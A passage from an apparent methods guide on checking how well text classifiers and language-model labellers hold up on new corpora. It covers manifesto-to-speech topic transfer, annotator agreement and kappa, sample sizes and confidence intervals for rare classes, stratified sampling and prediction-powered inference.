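With eight broad topics, accuracy fell substantially, from 0.641 on held-out manifesto statements to 0.507 on the speeches. The classifier still worked to some extent, since always guessing the most common topic would have scored 0.256 on the speeches. Recall for the economy fell from 0.737 to 0.540. The classifier tended to misfile manifesto statements under welfare but speeches under "political system", where it put 180 of the 720 speeches about the economy.

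The results for 44 narrower topics are more revealing. The table shows six of them, with shares calculated from the published counts.

| Topic | Share of manifesto statements | Share of speeches | Recall on manifestos | Recall on speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 6.3% | 4.2% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Law and order | 4.5% | 3.8% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Political authority | 3.5% | 18.6% | 0.46 | 0.57 |
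| Technology and infrastructure | 7.5% | 2.7% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Freedom and human rights | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Constitutionalism | 0.5% | 3.9% | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Political authority, which covers matters such as party competence and political stability, is far more common in speeches, and the classifier finds it at least as well there. Freedom and human rights is equally common in both corpora, but the classifier finds almost none of the speeches on it. Constitutionalism is about seven times as common in speeches, yet the classifier found only about two of the 162 speeches on it. A corpus can therefore differ from the source in one class while the classifier fails in another, or both can happen in the same class. Neither can be identified from the overall accuracy of 0.410 for the 44 topics. The published table gives only recall for these topics, so readers cannot tell from it how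 many speeches the classifier wrongly assigned to each.

These figures also make it possible to estimate how much of the lost accuracy came from the new mix of topics. If recall for every topic had stayed at its manifesto level, accuracy on the speeches would have been

sum over topics of (share of speeches × recall on manifestos) ≈ 0.487

Accuracy on manifestos was 0.538. The change in topic mix alone would have lowered accuracy by about five points, to 0.487, because speeches contain more of the topics that were already hard to recognise. The other eight points, from 0.487 to 0.410, reflect lower recall within topics. Part of that drop may come from document length, since the classifier was trained on single statements, while a speech can cover several topics and still gets only one label.

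Osnabrügge and colleagues could have partly predicted which topics would fail, since they report a correlation of 0.79 between a topic's accuracy on manifestos and its accuracy on speeches. A topic that does badly in the source domain will probably do badly elsewhere, but a good source score doesn't guarantee success there. "Law and order" and "technology" had almost the same recall on manifestos, but only "law and order" kept that recall on speeches.

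A stronger model did not close the gap. Aßenmacher, Sauter and Heumann (2023), in *Classifying multilingual party manifestos*, repeated the eight-topic test with BERT, which had an accuracy of 0.698 on manifestos and 0.561 on the speeches. Its accuracy was still 0.684 on manifestos published after the training period, so the change of genre lowered accuracy by about 14 points and the passage of a few years by about one. The smaller DistilBERT never predicted "no topic", a class that made up under 1 per cent of the manifesto statements in the original study but almost 5 per cent of the speeches.

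The labelled speeches were also useful for training a better classifier. According to *Topic Classification for Political Texts with Pretrained Language Models*, models fine-tuned on only a tenth of them, roughly 420 speeches, beat the classifiers trained on the manifestos. A researcher who does this needs to set aside other labelled speeches for testing.

### A classifier replaced and a category cut down

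Much smaller samples can also change what researchers do. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) studied political bias in 11 language models. They collected 88,110 answers to political statements and had to determine whether each answer agreed with its statement. An earlier study had done this with an off-the-shelf model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Faulborn and colleagues first tested that model on 264 randomly chosen answers. Two of them had labelled these answers independently, then settled their disagreements through discussion.

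The off-the-shelf model did so poorly that the researchers replaced it. One of them labelled another 1,320 answers, about 1.5 per cent of the total, and they fine-tuned a new version on these. Among answers classified with at least 90 per cent confidence, the new version's macro-F1 was 0.93, about twice the old model's. The new version also reached that confidence on about five times as many answers.

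The score of 0.93 covers only the answers that passed the confidence threshold, which were 182 of the 264 in the test. In the full dataset, about a third of the answers fell below the threshold. If evasive answers were excluded more often than clear ones, the language models would look more opinionated than they are.

The new classifier's remaining errors lean slightly towards disagreement. Its published precision and recall imply that it labelled 51 of the 182 answers as agreeing and 44 as disagreeing, while people labelled 55 and 39. The surplus of agreement therefore shrinks from 16 answers to seven. That may be chance in so small a sample, but the study measures bias from the difference between agreement and disagreement, so a high F1 alone does not show that the measure is accurate.

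In other cases the labels show that a classifier works for one purpose but not for another. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They used GPT-5-mini to sort each conversation by purpose (work, coursework or personal) and by type of use (asking for information, having a task done, or expressing oneself). One author then labelled about 50 conversations per country without seeing the model's answers.

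The model's labels for purpose matched the human labels in 88 per cent of the 194 usable conversations, and its labels for type of use matched in 81 per cent. However, it did badly on one type, expressive use. It found 78 per cent of the expressive conversations, but only 35 per cent of those it called expressive really were. It therefore overstates the share of expressive conversations by a factor of 0.78 / 0.35, or about 2.2, so a predicted share of 20 per cent would correspond to a true share of about 9 per cent. This correction is rough because the published figures imply that the sample contained at most about two dozen expressive conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella make no such correction and treat the model's figure as an upper bound.

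They also report that expressive use grew from a few per cent to a fifth or more over three years. If the error rates stayed the same, this growth is real, though smaller than it looks. But many of the false positives were conversations in which someone described a personal situation and then asked for practical help. If people gradually learned to give the chatbot more personal background, the false positive rate would have risen, and some of the apparent growth would be an artefact. Labels from early and late conversations could test this, but the published validation breaks agreement down by country, not by year.

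### When the labels are wrong

All these estimates treat the human labels as correct, but sometimes the labels are wrong and the classifier is right. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* reports tests of a model that separates political texts from others. The model did very well on every collection except one set of news articles, where its accuracy was 33 per cent. Every article in that set had been counted as political, without being labelled individually, because the set was made for studying political leaning. A manual check found that most of the articles the model had called non-political were in fact non-political.

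Trained coders also make mistakes, so some of the classifier's apparent errors on the speeches may be the coder's. Osnabrügge and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Manifesto Project coders matched the project's master labels with an accuracy of only 0.59 to 0.70, even after the categories had been merged into three.

Small labelling errors matter most when a class is rare. Suppose Reading A is true, and the annotators find every hostile post but also wrongly mark 1 per cent of the harmless ones as hostile. The 9,600 posts the classifier left unmarked include 22 real misses, and the annotators' mistakes would add about 96 false ones. Recall would then appear to be about 0.64 instead of 0.90, making a sound classifier look as if it were failing. A second person should therefore reread every supposed miss, which takes little time if there are few of them.

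### Cohen's kappa

To find out how reliable labels are, researchers usually have two people label the same documents independently. The share of identical labels is easy to understand, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance. It is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Chance agreement is the share of items they would agree on if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two annotators each call 50 of 100 posts hostile and agree on 90 posts. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

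Kappa becomes hard to interpret when one class dominates. If each annotator calls five of the 100 posts hostile, chance agreement is 0.905. Kappa is then 0.58 if three of the posts they call hostile are the same and 0.79 if four are, so one post changes it by about 0.2. If both annotators call all 100 posts harmless, observed and chance agreement are both 1, and kappa is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

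Equally skilled annotators also get a lower kappa on an unbalanced corpus. If two people each recognise 90 per cent of hostile posts, wrongly mark 5 per cent of harmless ones as hostile, and make their mistakes independently, their kappa is about 0.72 on a balanced sample. At the 2.3 per cent prevalence of Reading A, it is about 0.25, although their raw agreement rises from 86 to 90 per cent. A low kappa on a corpus dominated by one class therefore doesn't prove that the annotators are confused, but it does mean that their labels for the rare class are unreliable. In this example, most of the posts that either person marks as hostile would be harmless. The full table of both annotators' labels is more informative than kappa alone.

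### Two annotators and a greeting

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) published such a table. They studied how people's use of chatbots changes over time, partly with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify whether the chatbot had completed the user's task. To test these classifications, they labelled 300 conversations, 100 from each of the model's three labels, without seeing which label the model had given. The table covers the 254 conversations that both of them labelled.

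| | Annotator 2: not completed | Annotator 2: partially | Annotator 2: completed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: not completed | 15 | 7 | 51 | 73 |
| Annotator 1: partially | 1 | 12 | 30 | 43 |
| Annotator 1: completed | 1 | 7 | 130 | 138 |
| Total | 17 | 26 | 211 | 254 |

They agreed on 15 + 12 + 130 = 157 conversations, or 62 per cent. Chance agreement is

(73 × 17 + 43 × 26 + 138 × 211) / 254² ≈ 0.49

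and kappa is therefore (0.62 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.25. Chance agreement is high mainly because Annotator 2 called 83 per cent of the conversations completed.

In more than half of the 97 disagreements, Annotator 1 chose "not completed" and Annotator 2 chose "completed". Most of these conversations contained no real task. For instance, the user wrote "Hi" and the chatbot asked what it could do. It isn't obvious whether the chatbot completed the task in such a case, and the labelling instructions offered only the three labels. These disagreements come more from a problem with the category than from careless annotation.

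The annotators' disagreement also makes it impossible to state the model's accuracy. Of the conversations that the model called "not completed", 59 per cent deserved that label according to Annotator 1 and 13 per cent according to Annotator 2. The model is either mediocre or nearly useless for finding unfinished tasks, depending on which annotator is treated as correct.

The overall figures don't show this. In the sample, the model agreed with Annotator 1 on 52 per cent of labels and with Annotator 2 on 39 per cent. Hicke and Tomlinson then reweighted the results to match how often the model used each label in the whole collection, where "completed" was by far the most common. Agreement rose to 72 per cent with Annotator 1 and 81 per cent with Annotator 2. The order reversed because both the model and Annotator 2 labelled most conversations "completed". Hicke and Tomlinson concluded that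 the model's label mainly reflects whether the user had a concrete task at all, and they interpreted it with caution.

### Rules written for another kind of text

The greeting problem arises whenever written rules do not cover something in the new corpus. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) distinguishes wrong labels caused by misapplying a definition from those caused by an incomplete definition. It compares four established sets of rules for labelling protests in the news. One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by protesters, another includes riots if "a large number" of people take part, and a third sets no minimum size and includes online protests. A sentence about angry young people smashing shop windows would be a protest under only some of these rules.

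No definition is correct for every purpose, so a classifier can correctly apply the rules it was trained on and still give the wrong labels for a researcher's purpose. Halterman and Keith used simulations to show that neither a more accurate model nor a statistical correction based on human labels removes the bias this causes. If the human labels follow an incomplete definition, the correction moves the estimate towards the wrong value. They add that human annotators tend to ask about unclear cases, such as whether a strike counts, while a prompted language model gives a plausible label with no sign of doubt.

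A researcher can test whether a changed definition explains a classifier's errors by having the same posts labelled under both the old forum's rules and the new forum's, preferably by different people. Suppose recall on the new forum is 0.88 under the old rules and 0.30 under the new ones. The classifier still finds most of what it was trained to find, but the new moderators count far more remarks as hostile, which is called concept shift. If recall is 0.30 under both sets of rules, the classifier also fails by its original standard.

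It also helps to mix in some already-labelled posts from the old forum. If the annotators reproduce those labels but disagree with each other about the new posts, the labelling rules don't suit the new forum. If they disagree about both, they probably need more training or clearer rules.

Birkenmaier, Roth and Sen (2024), in *From Measurement Instruments to Data*, reused the New Zealand speeches to test other classifiers. They expected the speech labels to be comparable with manifesto labels because the coder had followed the same rules. That is a reasonable starting point, but the same rules can work differently in another genre. The Manifesto Project's rules apply to single statements, so a coder who has to choose one topic for a whole speech must also decide which of its topics matters most.

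Annotators should not see the classifier's answers while they work. On a one-class corpus, they would see "harmless, 99 per cent" beside nearly every post and could easily agree with it in doubtful cases. This would raise the classifier's apparent accuracy exactly where that accuracy is in question. For the same reason, the researcher should shuffle the marked and unmarked posts together and remove details that reveal where each came from.

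Annotators also need a way to record that a document is unclear or that the question does not apply. The researcher should report these cases, because dropping them removes the documents the classifier is most likely to get wrong. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella left out ambiguous conversations, though only a few. The researcher can instead simply calculate the results twice. Suppose that among 100 unmarked forum posts, annotators call five hostile, ten unclear and 85 harmless, and that 62 of 100 marked posts are hostile. If all the unclear posts are harmless, the classifier's recall is about 0.34. If all of them are hostile, it is about 0.15. Recall has fallen far below 0.90 in either case, so the researcher can reject Reading A without settling the unclear posts.

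## How many labels are needed, and which documents should be labelled?

Thirty labels can show whether the forum classifier has broken down, but if it still works, even 1,000 may be too few to measure its recall precisely. The number of labels a researcher needs depends on what they want to rule out, and choosing the right posts to label can make that number much smaller.

### Ruling out a collapse

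Among the 9,600 posts that the classifier left unmarked, about 0.23 per cent are hostile in Reading A and 23.4 per cent in Reading B. If a share *u* of these posts is hostile and people label *n* of them at random, the chance that they find no hostile post is about

(1 − *u*)ⁿ

The chance that 30 labelled posts are all harmless is 93 per cent in Reading A but 0.03 per cent in Reading B. Thirty harmless posts would therefore rule out Reading B, and Reading C even more firmly. The coder who labelled the New Zealand speeches needed about 45 seconds for each, and at that speed 30 posts take less than half an hour.

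Milder failures take more labels to rule out. On the forum full of sarcasm, about 10 per cent of the unmarked posts are hostile, and a sample of 30 would include none of them about 4 per cent of the time. With 60 labels, that chance falls to 0.2 per cent. If people find exactly one hostile post among 30, they should label more, because this would happen about 6 per cent of the time in Reading A and 14 per cent of the time on the sarcastic forum.

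### Measuring recall

A sample without hostile posts doesn't mean that there are none in the rest. The usual convention is to treat a value of *u* as plausible if it would produce such a clean sample at least 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *u*)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving gives approximately

highest plausible *u* = 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 labels and no hostile post, up to 1.5 per cent of the unmarked posts could still be hostile, which is 144 posts. If people have also checked all 400 marked posts and confirmed 205 of them, recall could be as low as 205 / (205 + 144), or 59 per cent.

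| Unmarked posts labelled, none hostile | Highest plausible share hostile | Posts missed at that share | Lowest plausible recall | Chance of such a clean sample in Reading A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 960 | 18% | 93% |
| 100 | 3% | 288 | 42% | 79% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 144 | 59% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 58 | 78% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 29 | 88% | 9% |

A large sample of unmarked posts with no hostile ones would be good evidence of high recall, but the researcher will probably not get one. Even in Reading A, where the classifier works, 1,000 unmarked posts contain two or three hostile ones on average. To measure recall to within five percentage points in that case, people would have to label about 3,300 of the 9,600 unmarked posts.

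Prevalence is much easier to estimate. After 200 clean labels, the estimated number of hostile posts in the forum is between 205 and 349, or 2.1 to 3.5 per cent. That range of 144 posts is small relative to 10,000 posts but large relative to 205 hostile ones. A researcher who wants only the share of hostile posts could stop labelling there, but a moderator who relies on the classifier to find them would need to continue.

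These figures assume that people label individual posts drawn at random. Whole threads are easier to read, but posts in the same thread tend to resemble each other. If people label ten posts from each of 20 threads, and the correlation between labels within a thread is 0.3, the 200 labels provide only about as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 54, independent labels. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 5.6 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent.

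### Confidence intervals for rare classes

Once people find a few hostile posts, the researcher needs a confidence interval instead of the rule of three. The textbook formula is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the hostile share of the sample. It relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain why the formula fails when *p* is close to 0 or 1. If none of 200 posts is hostile, *p* is zero and the interval has no width, as if people had proved that the classifier missed nothing. If one of them is hostile, the interval runs from −0.5 to 1.5 per cent, although a share can't be negative.

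Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of language models whose true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. With 100 questions, textbook 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 92.5 per cent of the time. These intervals do far worse when the class is rare. In Reading A, 63 per cent of samples of 200 unmarked posts contain no hostile post. The textbook interval misses the true share in all of those samples, so it can include the true share at most 37 per cent of the time.

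The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every value of *u* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated as if *u* were the true share. One hostile post in 200 gives an interval from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses the actual probability of each count instead of a bell-curve approximation. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because exact ones are usually wider than necessary. The extra width can be useful for very rare classes. In Reading A with 200 labels, the Wilson interval contains the true share about 92 per cent of the time and the exact interval about 99 per cent.

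### Why checking flagged documents is not enough

Researchers often check only the documents that a classifier has flagged, since these are few and interesting. This measures precision but not recall, because the documents the classifier missed are never checked.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify ChatGPT chats and study how often people get help from ChatGPT with paid online surveys. For one label, the model flagged 73 assisted submissions in which the survey's instructions seemed to prohibit AI. The researchers checked all 73 and confirmed 61, a precision of 83.6 per cent. They write that "Recall cannot be estimated" and that these cases cannot be used to estimate how common prohibited assistance is. They used the confirmed cases only to examine whether the workers got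 paid.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, also checked every flagged message in two sensitive categories. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. These counts are minimums, and they set a strict cut-off for both categories to maximise precision, which tends to lower recall. They also labelled ten random messages for each category, but the logs contain 391,562 messages, so a sample that small would probably include no examples of anything this rare.

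### Four misses in a very large group

Even when researchers sample the unflagged documents, a few misses can make recall very uncertain. In *COMPORCA*, Glass and Miron (2026) labelled all 4.2 million examples in OpenOrca, a collection of requests and model-written answers for training language models. They had a language model judge five times whether each answer did what the request asked. The five judgements were all "compliant" for 94.75 per cent of the examples, all "noncompliant" for 1.28 per cent, and mixed for the other 3.97 per cent.

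Glass and Miron then labelled 150 examples from each of these three groups. They confirmed 130 of the 150 unanimously noncompliant examples, a precision of 86.7 per cent, and found only four noncompliant answers among the 150 unanimously compliant ones. But the compliant group is 74 times as large:

noncompliant answers found ≈ 54,004 × 130/150 ≈ 46,800

noncompliant answers missed ≈ 4,011,762 × 4/150 ≈ 107,000

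recall ≈ 46,800 / (46,800 + 107,000) ≈ 30 per cent

If every labelled example counted equally, recall would be 130 out of 134, or 97 per cent. Glass and Miron report this figure when they compare their labels with other detection methods on the human-labelled sample, but it is weak evidence of recall across the whole corpus.

The 30 per cent recall estimate is very uncertain, because each miss represents about 26,700 examples. An exact confidence interval for four misses out of 150 runs from 0.7 to 6.7 per cent, so recall could be between about 15 and 61 per cent. The four misses could also be labelling mistakes, since two people who labelled the same 150 examples disagreed on 3.3 per cent of them. Glass and Miron call the misses "too few to draw implications from" and do not estimate how complete their labels are.

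Their data do support the weaker conclusion that the unanimous label would cover at most about a third of the noncompliant answers in the corpus, even if all four misses were mistakes. This limit comes from the mixed group, which the calculation above leaves out. People judged more than half of the sampled answers in that group noncompliant at every vote count.

### Sampling by predicted class

Sampling the marked and unmarked posts separately, as in the previous section, is a form of stratified sampling. A simple random sample of 300 forum posts would contain only about 12 marked ones, too few to measure precision. The researcher can instead take 100 marked and 200 unmarked posts.

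The labels then have to count according to how likely each post was to enter the sample. A marked post had a chance of 100 in 400, so it stands for four posts. An unmarked post had a chance of 200 in 9,600, so it stands for 48. If people find 62 hostile posts among the marked ones and 46 among the unmarked ones, the estimated number of hostile posts on the forum is

62 × 4 + 46 × 48 = 2,456

or about 25 per cent of all posts. Without the weights, the hostile share of the sample would be 36 per cent, a figure that depends on how the researcher happened to divide the labels.

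A standard rule for estimating prevalence is to divide the labels in proportion to each group's size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of the group that is hostile. This puts about 30 per cent of the labels on marked posts in Reading A and about 5 per cent in Reading B. Since the researcher doesn't know which reading is true, they can first label a small sample from both groups and use the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

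### Sampling by score

The classifier's scores can narrow the search further. Suppose 600 of the unmarked posts have a hostility score above 0.05, and these include 18 of the 22 misses in Reading A. Labelling 300 of the 600 at random would find about nine misses, each counted as two because only half the posts were labelled. Labelling 300 drawn at random from all the unmarked posts would find less than one miss on average.

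People still need to label some low-scoring posts. If the classifier gives veiled insults the same score as friendly posts, as it might in Readings B and C, most of the misses will be among the 9,000 posts with the lowest scores. Weighting can't account for those misses if the sample includes none of these posts.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest deals with this. Pinterest wants to know what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. Every day, its system samples content with

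weight = views × (risk score + ε)

The risk score comes from the platform's existing safety models, and the small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring content some chance of selection. A language model labels the sample, and people check some of its labels. The system then divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection, which removes the extra influence of high-scoring items.

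In three policy areas, violating items were 6 to 11 times as common in samples drawn using the risk scores as in samples drawn by views alone. In a simulation, using the scores narrowed the confidence interval by 46 per cent. But when Dobi and colleagues relied on the scores more heavily, by raising them to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary scores, because a few items then carried very large weights.

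With less informative simulated scores, the estimates stayed practically unbiased, but the interval became up to 63 per cent wider. A researcher can therefore use even an unreliable classifier to choose which documents to label without biasing the result, as long as every document has a known chance of selection. If the weights are badly chosen, more labels are needed for the same precision.

### When a rare class suddenly becomes more common

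Pinterest's language model also makes mistakes, and for rare classes its false positives matter most. Suppose 0.1 per cent of views go to violating content, and the model has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The measured share is then

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.1% × 99.9% ≈ 0.19%

which is almost twice the true share. Imperfect recall can hide at most the 0.1 per cent that exists, while false positives can come from the other 99.9 per cent. If the false positive rate rose to 0.2 per cent, the measured share would jump to 0.29 per cent without any change in the content.

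Dobi and colleagues therefore treat sudden rises as suspect until someone has investigated them. They relabel the same items and send the positives that most affect the estimate to human experts. If the experts confirm that the model is at fault, the team remeasures the model's error rates, applies the Rogan–Gladen correction and revises the figures for the affected days. For this, people label items drawn with the same selection probabilities as the main sample, because a test set chosen for convenience could misstate the error rates.

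A sudden fall deserves the same suspicion, since it may only mean that recall has dropped.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Human labels can also correct the classifier's predicted share directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the predicted share and subtract the average error in a labelled random sample:

estimated share = predicted share in corpus − (predicted share in sample − true share in sample)

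Suppose Reading B is true and people label 500 posts drawn at random from the whole forum. The classifier marked 25 of these posts (5.0 per cent), and people find 129 hostile ones (25.8 per cent). The estimate is

4.0 − (5.0 − 25.8) = 24.8 per cent

The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 25.8 per cent, while the true share is 25 per cent. Marked posts happened to be slightly more common in the sample than on the whole forum, and the formula adjusts for this.

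The method works however bad the predictions are, but the labelled posts must be a random sample of the external corpus, so labels from the old forum cannot be used. On the source test, the classifier marked 46 per cent of posts as hostile, and 50 per cent were. Putting these figures into the formula gives 4 − (46 − 50), or 8 per cent, which is wrong under all three readings. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, add that the researcher must not use the same labels both to train the classifier and to correct it. Otherwise the classifier would seem to make fewer errors than it does, and the confidence interval would be too narrow.

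*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to samples in which some documents are more likely to be selected than others. Its method, design-based supervised learning, was developed for social science and divides each document's error by that document's chance of selection. In the stratified sample of 300 posts, the 38 false positives count four times each and the 46 misses 48 times each, so the corrected count is 400 − 152 + 2,208, again 2,456. Every document must have a known, non-zero chance of selection. Egami and colleagues note that this excludes cases where documents from the new domain are not yet available at the time of labelling.

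They tested the method on 17 text collections, using 100 human labels in each and predictions from the language model Flan-UL2. On a misinformation collection, the model was right 77.6 per cent of the time, but its predicted shares were off by nine percentage points, and their 95 per cent intervals contained the true share less than 1 per cent of the time. The corrected intervals contained it 96 per cent of the time. The corrected estimates also had a smaller typical error than estimates from the human labels alone, 4.3 points against 5.0. On a toxicity collection, where the model was right only 56.6 per cent of the time, the two errors were nearly the same, at 4.9 and 5.0 points.

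### How much the predictions help

Prediction-powered inference can be less precise than using the human labels alone when the predictions are poor. *PPI++ (2023)* adds a tuning parameter that reduces the influence of poor predictions. This table shows the margins of error for the forum's prevalence, in percentage points, with 500 random labels and the best possible tuning.

| | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C |
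|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predictions and true labels | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Human labels alone | ±1.3 | ±3.8 | ±4.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.3 | ±3.9 | ±4.6 |
| Tuned version | ±1.0 | ±3.7 | ±4.4 |

In Reading A, tuning makes 500 labels as useful as roughly 900. In Readings B and C, the predictions add almost nothing because the classifier misses most of the hostile posts. The researcher therefore saves many labels only if the classifier works. For a yes-or-no classifier, the tuned estimate is practically the same as averaging the hostile shares of the marked and unmarked posts, weighted by the size of each group.

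With very few labels, tuning becomes unreliable because the researcher has to estimate from the same small sample how far to trust the predictions. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for data that follow a bell curve, tuning improves on human labels alone only if the correlation between predictions and true labels exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of labels. Hostility labels are yes or no, so this threshold is only a rough guide here. With 30 labels it is 0.19, just above the correlation in Reading B.

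The standard intervals for these methods also rely on the central limit theorem, so they can be far too narrow when the sample contains only a few errors. An exact interval for the unmarked posts is safer in that case.

### When human labels alone do better

Researchers often want to compare groups of documents instead of estimating a single share. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how well different combinations of human and model labels work for such comparisons in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They used 37 labelling tasks, 18 language models and 2,361 comparisons, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each comparison, they checked whether the labels led to the same conclusion as the complete set of human labels.

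Baumann and colleagues examined cases in which there was no real difference to find. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, researchers would have reported a difference in about 10 per cent of these cases. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining documents raised this to 30 to 40 per cent. Design-based supervised learning and a related correction reduced these false findings, but they missed real differences far more often than the uncorrected mix of human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points.

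With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall risk of a wrong conclusion, about 20 per cent on average. Using model labels alone gave a risk of 31 to 50 per cent, depending on the model. How the researchers chose the documents to label mattered much less than how they used the labels.

These results seem less favourable to combined methods than those of Egami and colleagues, but the tasks differ. Detecting a difference between two groups takes more precision than estimating one share. The strongest model Baumann and colleagues tested was GPT-4o, and predictions from current models may match human labels more closely, which would make combined methods more useful.

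The one exception they found was that adding a strong model's labels reduced the overall risk when researchers could get only very few human labels. This is little help if the model is the classifier being validated. With a correlation of 0.18, as in Reading B, its 10,000 predictions help about as much as 16 extra human labels on top of 500.
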